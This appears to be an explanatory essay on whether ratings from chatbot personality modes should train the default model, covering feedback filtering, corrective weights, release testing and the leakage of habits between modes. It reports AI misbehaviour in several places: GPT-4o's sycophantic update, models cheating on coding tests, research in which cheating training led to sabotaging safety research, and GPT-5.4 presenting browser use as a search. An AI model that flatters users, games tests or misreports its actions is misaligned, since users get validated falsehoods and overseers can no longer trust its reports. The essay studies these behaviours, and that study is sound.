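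To keep the feedback out reliably, the company would have to stop training the shared weights on it and keep replies written in the mode out of the training data for later models. It could still create personalities with system prompts alone, or train each one in a separate adapter, a small set of added weights that it can switch off. Prompts are enough for some purposes. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT‑5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational through a "Personality System Prompt Update". But OpenAI had thought it worthwhile to use training as well as prompts for the Nerdy personality, so a company that relied on prompts might have to accept weaker personalities.

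Even a strict rule against training on feedback from a mode would not keep out the tastes of people who like that mode. When OpenAI retired Nerdy, it moved that personality's users to the default. After that, a filter that sorted ratings by mode would have counted their ratings as default ones, though they presumably still liked nerdy replies. That may be right, since they were now rating the default's replies.

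## The case for using it with labels, weights and release tests

A company can train its default model on some of the feedback from Quirky users without using all of it. It can record which personality was on when a user rated a reply, train the default model only on feedback that would apply to anyone, limit how much that feedback counts, and check the default model for unwanted changes before release. Under these rules, if a Quirky user points out that an explanation of photosynthesis names the wrong gas, the company can use that correction to train the default model. If the same user clicks thumbs-up without a comment, the company leaves the click out of the default model's training, because the user may just have liked the jokes.

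On this view, corrections from personality modes are valuable, but tastes from those modes don't belong in the default model. The approach only works if the company can tell the two apart and notices when it has mixed them up.

### Sorting the feedback

Recording the mode should be easy, because the company already has to know the setting to build the system prompt. The record also needs to include custom instructions and saved memories, and to stay attached to any reply the company saves as an example for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

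Deciding which feedback applies to everyone is harder. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave that job to a model, which passed 47.9% of the feedback from ordinary chats and agreed with a human reviewer about 86% of the time. The same error rate would do more damage in a personality mode, where less of the feedback is of general use. Suppose that the filter is right 86% of the time about both kinds of feedback, and that only 20% of a mode's feedback applies to everyone. Then the share of admitted feedback that should have stayed out is

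(0.80 × 0.14) / (0.80 × 0.14 + 0.20 × 0.86) ≈ 39%

For ordinary chats, the same calculation gives about 15%. The company could keep feedback only if two filters both approve it. If their errors were independent, this would cut the 39% to about 10%, but it would also discard 26% of the useful feedback. Two models trained on similar data would probably share many of their mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. Some of the mode's tastes will get past any such filter, so supporters also call for limits on the feedback's weight and a test before release.

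### The flattering update of April 2025

The main evidence for those safeguards comes from April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The ratings used to train that update came from ChatGPT as a whole, so the episode does not show whether ratings from a personality mode are worse than others.

OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually, but together they made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

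One of the changes was the reward signal based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This can happen without any change to the primary reward itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.6 higher than a flattering one on the primary reward, and the flattering reply scores 0.9 higher on the ratings reward. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, the honest reply leads overall by

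0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.30

At 60% the two replies tie, and below that, training favours flattery. A limit on the weight of user ratings is meant to keep the figure above 60%.

OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and other parts of the update may have contributed. The company had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. It also reports that Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The ratings reward therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

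Before launch, the update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use a fixed set of prompts, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and none of the launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of New York Times reporting, states that the version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. It also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management overruled them. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was,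 but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers from users than to the doubts of people who had studied the replies.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act quickly because it still had an earlier model with more balanced replies. When it traced the goblin habit to its source a year later, it was already training the next model, which had the same habit.

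OpenAI had offline evaluations, a user trial and expert testers, and it still released the model, so opponents of sharing can argue that a promise to test the default may offer little protection. Supporters can reply that no launch test measured flattery and the testers had no power to stop the release. A company can correct both faults, although after adding a test for flattery it may next need a test for something else.

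### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try a model before launch.

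Three months later, OpenAI reported progress on sycophancy in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, then used the scores as a reward signal in training. On the offline test, where lower is better, GPT‑4o scored 0.145 and GPT‑5's main model scored 0.052. In early online trials, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI does not say whether the same grader produced the training scores and the test results. If so, the model may have learned to satisfy that particular grader, and the real improvement could be smaller.

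OpenAI kept training on user feedback in the same model family. It continuously trained GPT‑5's router, the component that chooses which model answers a request, on signals such as when users switched models, which replies they preferred, and measured correctness. Including correctness gives the company a check that doesn't depend on whether people were pleased, which a reward based only on ratings lacks.

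It is harder to tell how firmly OpenAI has kept its promise about blocking launches. In August 2026 it replaced ChatGPT's everyday models. One of the new ones, GPT‑5.6 Sol, did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm: 90.1% of its messages complied with policy, down from 96.7%, a statistically significant drop. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's card for that release, says the company had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online tests and would investigate the disparity after launch.

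An important difference from 2025 is that the online tests counted bad replies, not just what users liked. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult and not meant to represent ordinary use. Even so, OpenAI again let favourable results from live users outweigh an unfavourable offline result, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of its promise.

Neither that card nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists a section on sycophancy, although the GPT‑5 card did. OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the results. In October 2026 the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was placing more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting users when justified, but the report is weak evidence of what happens in training. Failing some of OpenAI's tests can now block a model's use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*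 (2026), that model had to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Those rules respond to the danger of a model with strong hacking abilities, and it is unclear whether a change in the default model's tone could also block a release.

The April 2025 episode also gave OpenAI a reason to offer more personalities. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the update, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". As more users customize ChatGPT, more of its ratings will come from outside the default, and OpenAI has to decide how to count those ratings.

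### Correcting for who rates

If a company pools the ratings from all its users, the result is an average in which each group counts according to how much feedback it gives:

pooled preference = sum over groups of s_g × p_g

Here s_g is the share of all feedback that comes from group g, and p_g is the proportion of that group who prefer a given reply. Survey researchers face the same problem when some kinds of people answer more often than others, and they correct it with weights. For a personality mode, the weight would be

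corrective weight = share of use / share of feedback

Suppose that a mode accounts for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies, as Nerdy did, and that its users rate replies four times as often as everyone else. The other figures in this example are invented. The mode then supplies 0.025 × 4 / (0.025 × 4 + 0.975) = 9.3% of the ratings. To correct for this, each of its ratings gets a weight of 2.5 / 9.3 = 0.27. If 90% of its users and 40% of the others prefer a playful reply to a plain one, the pooled preference for the playful reply is 44.7% without weights and 41.3% with them.

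The plain reply wins either way. For the playful one to win, the mode would have to supply 20% of the ratings, and with 2.5% of the replies its users would have to rate 9.75 times as often as everyone else. That might suggest that weights hardly matter for a mode of this size, but reinforcement learning (RL) responds to the size of the gap between scores as well as to which reply is ahead. In a standard simplified model of RL,

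new share of a style ∝ old share × e^(r/β)

where r is the style's score from the reward model and β is again the pull towards the model's earlier behaviour. If the model starts out playful half the time and β is 0.2, the three policies lead to these results:

| Treatment of the mode's ratings | Mode's share of the total weight | Pooled preference for playful | Playful replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
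| Counted like all others | 9.3% | 44.7% | 25% |
| Given the corrective weight | 2.5% | 41.3% | 15% |
| Left out | 0% | 40.0% | 12% |

Without weights, the default would be playful about twice as often as if it learned only from the other users, even though the majority never changed. The corrective weight removes most of the difference. A different β would change the percentages but not their order.

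Weights make the data somewhat less precise, because some ratings count for little. A common estimate is

effective number of ratings = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In this example the company loses about 5% of its effective data. The loss is much greater when a group rates rarely. If people using the Efficient personality made up 10% of use but gave only 1% of the ratings, each of their ratings would get a weight of 10, and the effective number of ratings would fall by 45%. A few unusual people could then distort the estimate of the whole group's preferences. Companies therefore need to cap individual weights and accept that groups who seldom rate will remain somewhat underrepresented.

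The company also has to decide whether to measure a mode's use by replies or by people. If people in a mode send twice as many messages as others, a mode with 2.5% of the replies has only 1.3% of the people. Weighting by replies gives heavy users more influence. Counting people seems fairer for a default model meant to suit anyone who opens the app, because it gives everyone equal influence, although the published figure for Nerdy counts replies.

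People in a personality mode were partly rating how well a reply suits the character they chose, and no choice of weights changes that. Suppose the company asked its Quirky users which reply the default should give, and only half of them chose the playful one. The properly weighted preference for that reply would then be 40.25% instead of 41.3%, a trivial difference because the mode is so small.

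Even correct weights could leave a significant error if half of all use came from people with a customized setting. If these people rated as often as everyone else, every weight would be 1. With the same preferences as before, the pooled figure for the playful reply would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. If the customized users were instead asked about the default and split evenly, the figure would be 45%. The company would therefore wrongly conclude that most users wanted the playful reply in the default. Weights work best as a limit on the harm from feedback that should have been filtered out, but they can't turn a judgement about Quirky into a judgement about the default.

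### Rules that protect a small group

Weighting by use gives a small group a small voice. Some researchers consider this unfair and have proposed rules that pay special attention to the group that the model serves worst. Group-robust optimization trains a model to minimize the largest loss, or prediction error, found in any group:

minimize over models the maximum over groups of loss_g

In the example, a reward model that can't see the setting has to predict the same preference for everybody. If it predicts 40%, it is badly wrong about the Quirky users, and if it predicts 90%, it is badly wrong about the others. The larger of the two groups' losses is lowest at 50%, where the playful and plain replies get equal scores. The mode's 2.5% of use has as much influence as the other 97.5%, because the rule ignores group size.

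MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, applies a similar idea to the assistant itself. It estimates a separate reward for each group and trains the model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Suppose that the default gives a playful reply with probability t and that users are satisfied when they get the style they prefer. Then

satisfied Quirky users = 0.1 + 0.8t

satisfied other users = 0.6 − 0.2t

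A company that wanted to satisfy the most people would choose t = 0. MaxMin gives t = 0.5, where 50% of each group is satisfied. That lowers the share of satisfied ordinary users from 60% to 50% to make the default better for a small group that has already switched it off. If that group's own mode always gave playful replies, 90% of the group would be satisfied.

These rules, which give the smallest group the most protection, make more sense for people who can't change the setting that serves them badly. If the default model misinterpreted a regional dialect, for example, its speakers couldn't fix the problem by choosing another personality, and an average over all users would hide their difficulty. The case for the rules is weak when the company already serves a group's taste in a separate mode.

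A company that doesn't record which mode feedback came from still uses a rule for combining groups' preferences, whether or not it means to. If a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on data in which every pair of replies is compared equally often, it ranks the replies by their total number of wins. This is because, at the best fit, each reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so a reply with more wins must have a higher score. The ranking is the same as in a Borda count, a voting method in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it.

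A Borda count can give a minority more influence than a vote between two replies would. Suppose the reward model compares 11 styles. Users of the mode rank playful first and plain last, while everyone else ranks plain first and playful second. Playful then leads plain by 10 points on each mode user's ballot and trails it by one on every other ballot. If the mode supplies 9.3% of the ratings, playful gains an average of 0.93 points per ballot on plain and loses 0.91, so it ranks first, although over 90% of the raters prefer plain. With the corrective weight, playful gains only 0.25 and loses 0.98, so plain ranks first. The example is extreme, but it shows that the 20% threshold for a contest between two replies does not guarantee safety when there are many options.

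### Telling the model which group was asking

A reward model given the personality setting can learn what Quirky users prefer and what other users prefer, instead of compromising between them. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *COMPO* using Reddit, where communities often discuss the same questions but approve of different answers. They collected over a million pairs of comments from 187 communities on politics, history, science, finance and gender. They counted a comment as preferred if it was posted later than the other but got at least twice as many upvotes, since earlier comments have longer to collect votes. Then they trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, to favour the preferred comments, with the community's name in front of each question.

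GPT‑4 judged the answers by guessing which of two the community would upvote more. It chose answers from the model trained with community names over those from a model trained without them in 55% of comparisons on gender, 60% on politics and 62% on history. When Kumar and colleagues gave the model the name of a random community from the same field, its answers won only 41% of comparisons on politics and 48% on finance against answers written with the correct name. The model had evidently learned something about each community as well as about Reddit in general.

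People asked to predict the upvotes agreed less strongly. They favoured the model with community names in 46.5% of cases and the other model in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. Most were not active members of the community, and they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.36). The benefit was even smaller in a separate test with reward models, where information about the community raised prediction accuracy from 63.4% to 64.2% on politics and from 66.1% to 66.2% on science.

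Labels may be more useful for personality modes than for Reddit communities. Kumar and colleagues found that the community's name helped less when the question itself revealed the community. A question about photosynthesis doesn't reveal whether the user has chosen Quirky, so the model would learn the difference only from the label. They also found that training a model to imitate preferred answers with the community's name attached produced little or no adaptation, and that the benefit came from training on preferences. A company that labelled only its SFT examples might therefore find that the labels had little effect.

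Kumar and colleagues did not test how their labelled model answers without a community name. That situation matters most for the default model, because a user who has changed no settings supplies no name. Their model without names was a separate one. The closest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, whose model did about as well without the user summaries it had trained on. A company can reduce the uncertainty by treating the default as a group with its own label and ratings, but it would still need to test whether the model follows the labels.

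### Testing the default with and without the feedback

The filter, the weights and the labels could each fail without anyone noticing, so the position depends heavily on the test before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that could serve as the basis for this test. The company takes recent conversations, removes an old reply, and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then counts kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After the launch, OpenAI runs the same count on real conversations to see how accurate its forecast was.

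In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues evaluated the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies might get a forecast of 15. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older test, which used deliberately difficult prompts.

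It also made some large errors. GPT‑5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues could not show that the forecasts for GPT‑5.4 were better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Many rates did stay about the same, and the method was more useful for those that changed. Most of its largest errors seem to have come from imperfect copies of the real product, which OpenAI expects to improve.

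This method compares a new model with an old one, and the two differ in many ways. If the new model jokes more, the company can't tell from the comparison whether the Quirky feedback was responsible. To find out, it would need to train two models from the same starting point on the same data, adding the mode feedback to the training data for only one. It would then compare their replies to the same conversations from default users, using the default system prompt.

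Some comparisons are obvious, such as the rates of factual errors, flattery, jokes and warnings about serious flaws in a user's plan. Default users could also choose between the two models' replies without knowing which model wrote which. To find changes nobody had predicted, the company could have another model read pairs of replies and list the differences. Researchers would then count each listed trait in a fresh set of conversations. Without that second step, they would raise false alarms, since checking 100 unaffected traits at the usual 5% significance level flags about five of them by chance.

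The rarer a trait is, the more replies the company needs to test for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in joking replies from 5% to 6%, it would need about 8,100 replies from each model. For a verbal habit that rose from one reply in 10,000 to two, it would need about 235,000. Both are feasible for a company that has replayed over a million conversations. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also replays one reply at a time, so it could miss a model that becomes more flattering over a long conversation.

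The cost of training is a greater obstacle. Training involves random choices, so two models trained on identical data can differ a little. If repeated runs typically differ by one percentage point in how often they joke, a one-point difference between the two test models could be due to chance, however many replies the company collects. The company would have to train several models of each kind or use smaller ones, which may not pick up habits in the same way as the model it plans to release.

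The April 2025 update shows that the company should make the comparison at the end of development. OpenAI had tested changes separately, and the problem appeared when it combined them. Suppose that 4% of a model's replies are flattering, that adding either a ratings reward or a change to memory alone raises this to 5%, and that adding both raises it to 12%. Testing the ratings reward on the old model would show an increase of only one percentage point, but removing it from the finished model, which is the one users will get, would show a decrease of seven.

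The model trained without mode feedback must not learn from it indirectly either. If its SFT examples include replies from an earlier model that learned from Quirky users, both models will learn the same whimsy and the comparison will find no difference. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI found goblins in its SFT data. To run the test, a company has to start keeping records before it first trains on mode feedback, including which earlier model wrote each saved reply.

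The company should decide beforehand what result would stop it from using the feedback. It might require fewer factual errors in the default and no increase in flattery beyond a stated margin. If the model failed, staff could tighten the filter, reduce the weight or leave out that mode's feedback, and then repeat the test. These steps would be hard to fit into Cursor's five-hour release schedule. A company that trains that fast could collect mode feedback continuously and use it to train the default only in its larger, less frequent updates.

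## Does behaviour rewarded in one mode stay in that mode?

Supporters and opponents of sharing feedback would have less to disagree about if a company used Quirky users' feedback only to improve Quirky and the jokes stayed there. But the goblins spread beyond Nerdy. In experiments on small models, some habits stay almost entirely under the prompt used in training, while others spread to nearly every prompt. Researchers can partly predict which habits will spread.

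### Why a prompt may not contain a habit

Training that changes Quirky replies also changes weights that the default uses, and the training objective does nothing to discourage side effects. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), for example, minimizes

loss = −average of log P(reply | mode's prompt, user's message)

Every term in the loss includes the mode's prompt, so two models that write equally good Quirky replies get the same loss, even if one of them also jokes with people who never chose Quirky. The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning (RL) when a company applies a reward only in the mode.

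A very simple model shows what determines the amount of leakage. Suppose that the odds of a goblin mention in mode m follow

log(odds in mode m) = a + b_m

where a is shared by all modes and b_m belongs to one. Training in Nerdy can raise a, b_Nerdy or both. Ordinary gradient training would raise both equally, because they have the same effect on Nerdy replies. If training multiplies the odds of a goblin by nine in Nerdy, it then multiplies them by three everywhere else. If nearly all the change goes into a, the odds rise by the same factor in every mode, which resembles what OpenAI saw with and without the Nerdy prompt. If nearly all of it goes into b_Nerdy, hardly anything leaks.

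A real model has billions of weights and no such tidy division. But there is evidence that something like the shared number a exists.

### Distance from the default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that this persona also influences the characters it plays under other prompts. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt. When they gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the model without this training accepted none.

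If the hypothesis is right, training under a prompt that produces something close to the default persona should change the shared part of the model and spread widely. Training under a prompt for a very different character should have a more local effect. To test this, Zhao and colleagues measured

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A habit that appears in 60% of replies under the training prompt and 5% under the others has a narrowness of 55 points, while one that appears equally often under every prompt has a narrowness of zero.

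They used SFT to teach four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' answers to maths problems, and cheating on coding tests. They taught each behaviour to both Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B under each of 15 system prompts, which made 120 models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", several characters such as an angel and a journalist, and the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

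Before training, they estimated how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona. They put the prompt before 10,000 passages of web text, averaged the model's internal activations at the end of the input, and compared the result with the average for no system prompt. The greater the distance, the narrower the behaviour tended to be after training, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. A company can therefore use distance to rank prompts by risk, but, as Zhao and colleagues also warn, not to predict how many default replies will change.

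They also looked for the habit inside the models by replacing a trained model's activations with the untrained model's, either at the system prompt or at the fixed text that opens every assistant reply. Replacing activations at the system prompt removed much of a narrow goblin habit, but the opening text mattered more when the habit was broad. Because that text is the same in all modes, this is some evidence for a shared component and not just a correlation between two scores.

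The goblin habit taught under OpenAI's Nerdy sentence had a narrowness of 61.9 points, so it mostly stayed under that prompt. Agreeing with users had a narrowness of only 26.0 points, and cheating on coding tests had 18.5. A company that checked this prompt only for goblins would have wrongly concluded that it contained habits well.

The training examples for agreement showed the model praising users who were right before confirming their answers, but the test used questions where users were wrong. Some of the agreement under other prompts may have existed before training, but the result is still relevant to a mode such as Friendly. Its users might reward warm confirmations that happen to be correct, which might make the default model more likely to confirm mistakes.

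### Earlier training can remove the boundary

A company trains a personality mode into a model that has already been through many rounds of training, often with the default prompt. Zhao and colleagues imitated this by teaching a behaviour first with no system prompt and then again with one. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared under prompts other than the one used in the second stage.

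| Behaviour | Default training only | Mode training only | Both, default first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Cheating on coding tests | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

Mode training alone produced almost no goblins in replies outside the mode. When it followed the earlier training, it raised the rate of goblins in those replies from 46.4% to 68.0%. The model had apparently learned to mention goblins as a general habit, so encouraging the habit in one mode strengthened it everywhere.

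Earlier training on a different behaviour also made later training less narrow. Training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of later training in agreement from 20.7 to 7.4 points. Zhao and colleagues found that the goblin training had moved the other prompts' personas closer to the default.

They then deliberately moved a persona closer to the default. Under the Nerdy sentence, they trained the model to reproduce its own default responses to 8,000 web texts unrelated to the four behaviours. When they later taught cheating under that sentence, its narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, so the cheating was just as common elsewhere. The narrowness of agreement fell from 26.0 to 5.6, but the narrowness of goblins fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Closeness to the default can't be the whole explanation, because a control that made one unrelated character more like another also reduced the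 narrowness of agreement, to 16.9.

Companies want Quirky to be as accurate and careful as the default, and one way to achieve that is to train it on the default's answers. But the experiment suggests that this training could make later Quirky feedback more likely to leak into the default.

### Naming the trait in the prompt

Developers can also try to contain an unwanted trait by asking for it during training. Two separate papers titled *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, described this method in October 2025. If a set of useful replies is also flattering, the developer trains on them with a system prompt that requests flattery, then removes the request before deploying the model.

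The method works because training changes a model less when the model already gives the training examples a high probability. Suppose the examples are maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. With no instruction, the model might have a 1% chance of answering in Spanish. In a simple two-way choice, each example pushes the model towards Spanish with a strength of 1 minus that probability, or 0.99. If a system prompt with an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, about 20 times smaller. Training still pushes the model strongly towards capital letters, because the prompt doesn't cover them.

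Anthropic's *persona selection model* suggests another reason. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Anthropic argues that the model infers what sort of character would cheat and becomes more like it. If the prompt requests the cheating, the cheating is weaker evidence about the assistant's character.

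A personality prompt acts as an accidental inoculation. The Quirky prompt explains why the replies are whimsical, so training on them with the prompt should leave the default less whimsical than training on them without it. The prompt gives less protection against habits it does not mention. In RL, a developer often scores several rollouts for the same message and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. If the prompt makes every rollout playful, playfulness gives none of them an advantage, but mentioning a goblin can if only some of them do it.

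Researchers who repeated inoculation experiments in seven setups found that naming the trait explains only part of the effect. A model can learn to associate everything in its training examples with any fixed text that accompanies them. In one test, the examples were in French and playful, and the fixed text requested a playful response. Without that text, the trained model was not playful, but it had also mostly stopped answering in French, a behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. Unrelated text sometimes suppressed traits too, although it strengthened them in the Spanish test.

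When the researchers replaced the fixed request with thousands of rewordings, the French largely returned and the playfulness rose only slightly. Rewording also brought back the unwanted trait in most of the other setups. They generally ran each condition once, on fairly weak models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

These results suggest that behaviour rewarded under custom instructions may spread to the default model more than behaviour rewarded in Quirky. Quirky users all share one prompt, which the model can learn to associate with whimsy. Custom instructions differ from person to person, so the model has no fixed text to associate with a habit. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

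Training with a fixed system prompt doesn't always contain the behaviour either. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice under the system prompt "The session number is 849172." The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with that prompt and 48.8% with other prompts. When the training prompt instead described a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. The character contained the behaviour better than the number did, as the persona hypothesis predicts, but the comparison covers only one character and a few arbitrary strings.

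A model can also come to associate a style with a subject instead of a prompt. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to answer one kind of task in bold and another in plain text, with instructions specifying the format. As training went on, the model increasingly ignored the instructions and used whichever format it had learned for that task. If people mostly use Quirky for science questions and Efficient for code, the model might learn to answer science questions whimsically. A student on the default personality who asked about photosynthesis would then get a whimsical answer without any Quirky prompt.

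### How RL picks up unrewarded habits

Zhao and colleagues taught goblins by having models imitate examples full of them. OpenAI's Nerdy reward worked differently, by favouring some of the model's own replies over others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how such training can spread a trait that the reward was not meant to encourage. They derive an equation that the biologist George Price had introduced for evolution:

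change in the trait's average = Cov(w, s)

Here s measures the trait in a reply, and w is the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that is either present or absent, s is 1 or 0. The covariance is positive if replies with the trait become more likely on average. Suppose 10% of Quirky replies contain an invented creature and training makes those replies 20% more likely. The new rate is 12%, so the covariance is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02.

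The equation applies whether or not the trait caused the reward. If the best explanations of photosynthesis also mention goblins, rewarding good explanations makes mentions of goblins more common. Soubki and colleagues first showed this with a simulated model that had 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but a trait that tended to accompany good answers still became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor answers became rarer.

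They then trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, they changed a wrong suggestion and checked whether the model's answer changed too. The equation closely tracked how sycophancy changed during training, in versions of the training where the suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time.

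The equation can explain why goblins became more common in Nerdy replies. It does not predict how many would appear in default replies, because the reward was never applied to those. The probabilities of default replies changed only through the shared weights, and a developer would have to measure that change before putting it into the equation.

How common a habit is at the start matters too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, borrows from population genetics to predict how behaviours change during RL:

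push per batch = learning constant × how common the behaviour is × its average advantage under the reward

A related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would improve, with a correlation of 0.79 across 318 training runs. By the formula above, if a personality prompt raises a habit's frequency from one reply in a thousand to one in a hundred, RL reinforces the habit ten times as strongly, at least at first. A company could therefore build up a habit in Quirky that the same reward would barely have affected in the default.

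Training many modes at once may favour traits that work across modes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many settings, such as seeking reward. In the simplified mathematical model used in the post *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

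For personality modes, this suggests that a joke rewarded only in Quirky is less likely to become a general habit than behaviour that earns approval in every mode. That would favour correct answers, but it might also favour flattery. If Cynical, Friendly and Quirky users all click thumbs-up when the model praises their ideas, training on all three modes would teach it to praise ideas in general. Agreement between modes therefore doesn't show that the preferred reply is honest.

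### Tastes that pass through scores

A trait can also spread when no reply contains any visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented words or numbers. A judge made from the same original model scored the lists. The judge either had a system prompt telling it that it loved a particular animal or had acquired the preference through fine-tuning. The student, the model being trained, never saw the judge's prompt or anything the judge wrote.

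Kim and Choi took students whose judges preferred different animals and compared them after 80 training steps. They ran 48 versions of the experiment, excluded two that failed a validity check, and found a reliable shift towards the judge's animal in 17. Among those 17 and a closely related borderline group, there were six versions in which the student had written only numbers. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' scores.

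The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several versions the student's choice of animal hardly changed. The experiment also used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and these traits appeared in some students' answers.

A reward model trained on Quirky ratings could pass on preferences in the same way. If the company built it from the assistant's own model and used it to score default replies, it might favour subtle patterns that make the assistant more Quirky even when every reply looks plain. Deleting jokes from the training data would not prevent that. However, Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Their result is a reason to be careful about AI judges and reward models, but not evidence that users' clicks carry hidden traits by themselves.

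### Why the Nerdy prompt did not contain the goblins

Any explanation of why goblin mentions spread beyond the Nerdy mode is conjecture. The opening sentence of the prompt was probably not the cause, since it largely confined goblin mentions to the mode in Zhao and colleagues' small models.

Training history seems the most likely cause, since ChatGPT already mentioned goblins occasionally outside Nerdy. In the two-stage experiment, the model already had the habit under the default prompt, and training it in one mode made it grow everywhere. But that model mentioned goblins in nearly half its replies before the mode training began, much more often than ChatGPT did by default. The experiment does not show whether a rare habit would also grow everywhere.

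The Nerdy prompt also encouraged playful language without mentioning goblins. It may therefore have kept playfulness in general from spreading to the default model, but not the goblin references that the reward happened to favour.

OpenAI's suspicion that reused rollouts strengthened the habit is plausible, but imitation alone may not have been enough. When researchers fine-tuned a series of models, each on the previous model's replies, traits mostly faded or stayed the same. Traits could grow steadily when the researchers kept training one model to prefer its own outputs, but not when they reinitialized the models. In OpenAI's case, the Nerdy reward may have kept renewing a habit that copying alone would only have preserved.

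OpenAI could test the first explanation by repeating the Nerdy training on a model whose earlier data contained no goblins. If goblins then appeared only in Nerdy mode, the earlier data would be the likely cause of the original spread. If they still spread to other modes, something about RL or the reward would be a better explanation.

### Penalizing changes to the default

Developers may not need to know why a habit leaks in order to reduce the leakage. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour under the default prompt:

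loss = training loss in the mode + KL(original default replies ‖ new default replies)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the original default model mentions goblins in 1% of replies and the new one does in 2%, the penalty for that difference alone is about 0.003. At 50%, it is about 0.64. In practice the method compares the probabilities of all the words, so it can discourage a change that nobody has thought to look for.

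They tested the penalty on models trained under "You are a helpful assistant", where habits had spread widely.

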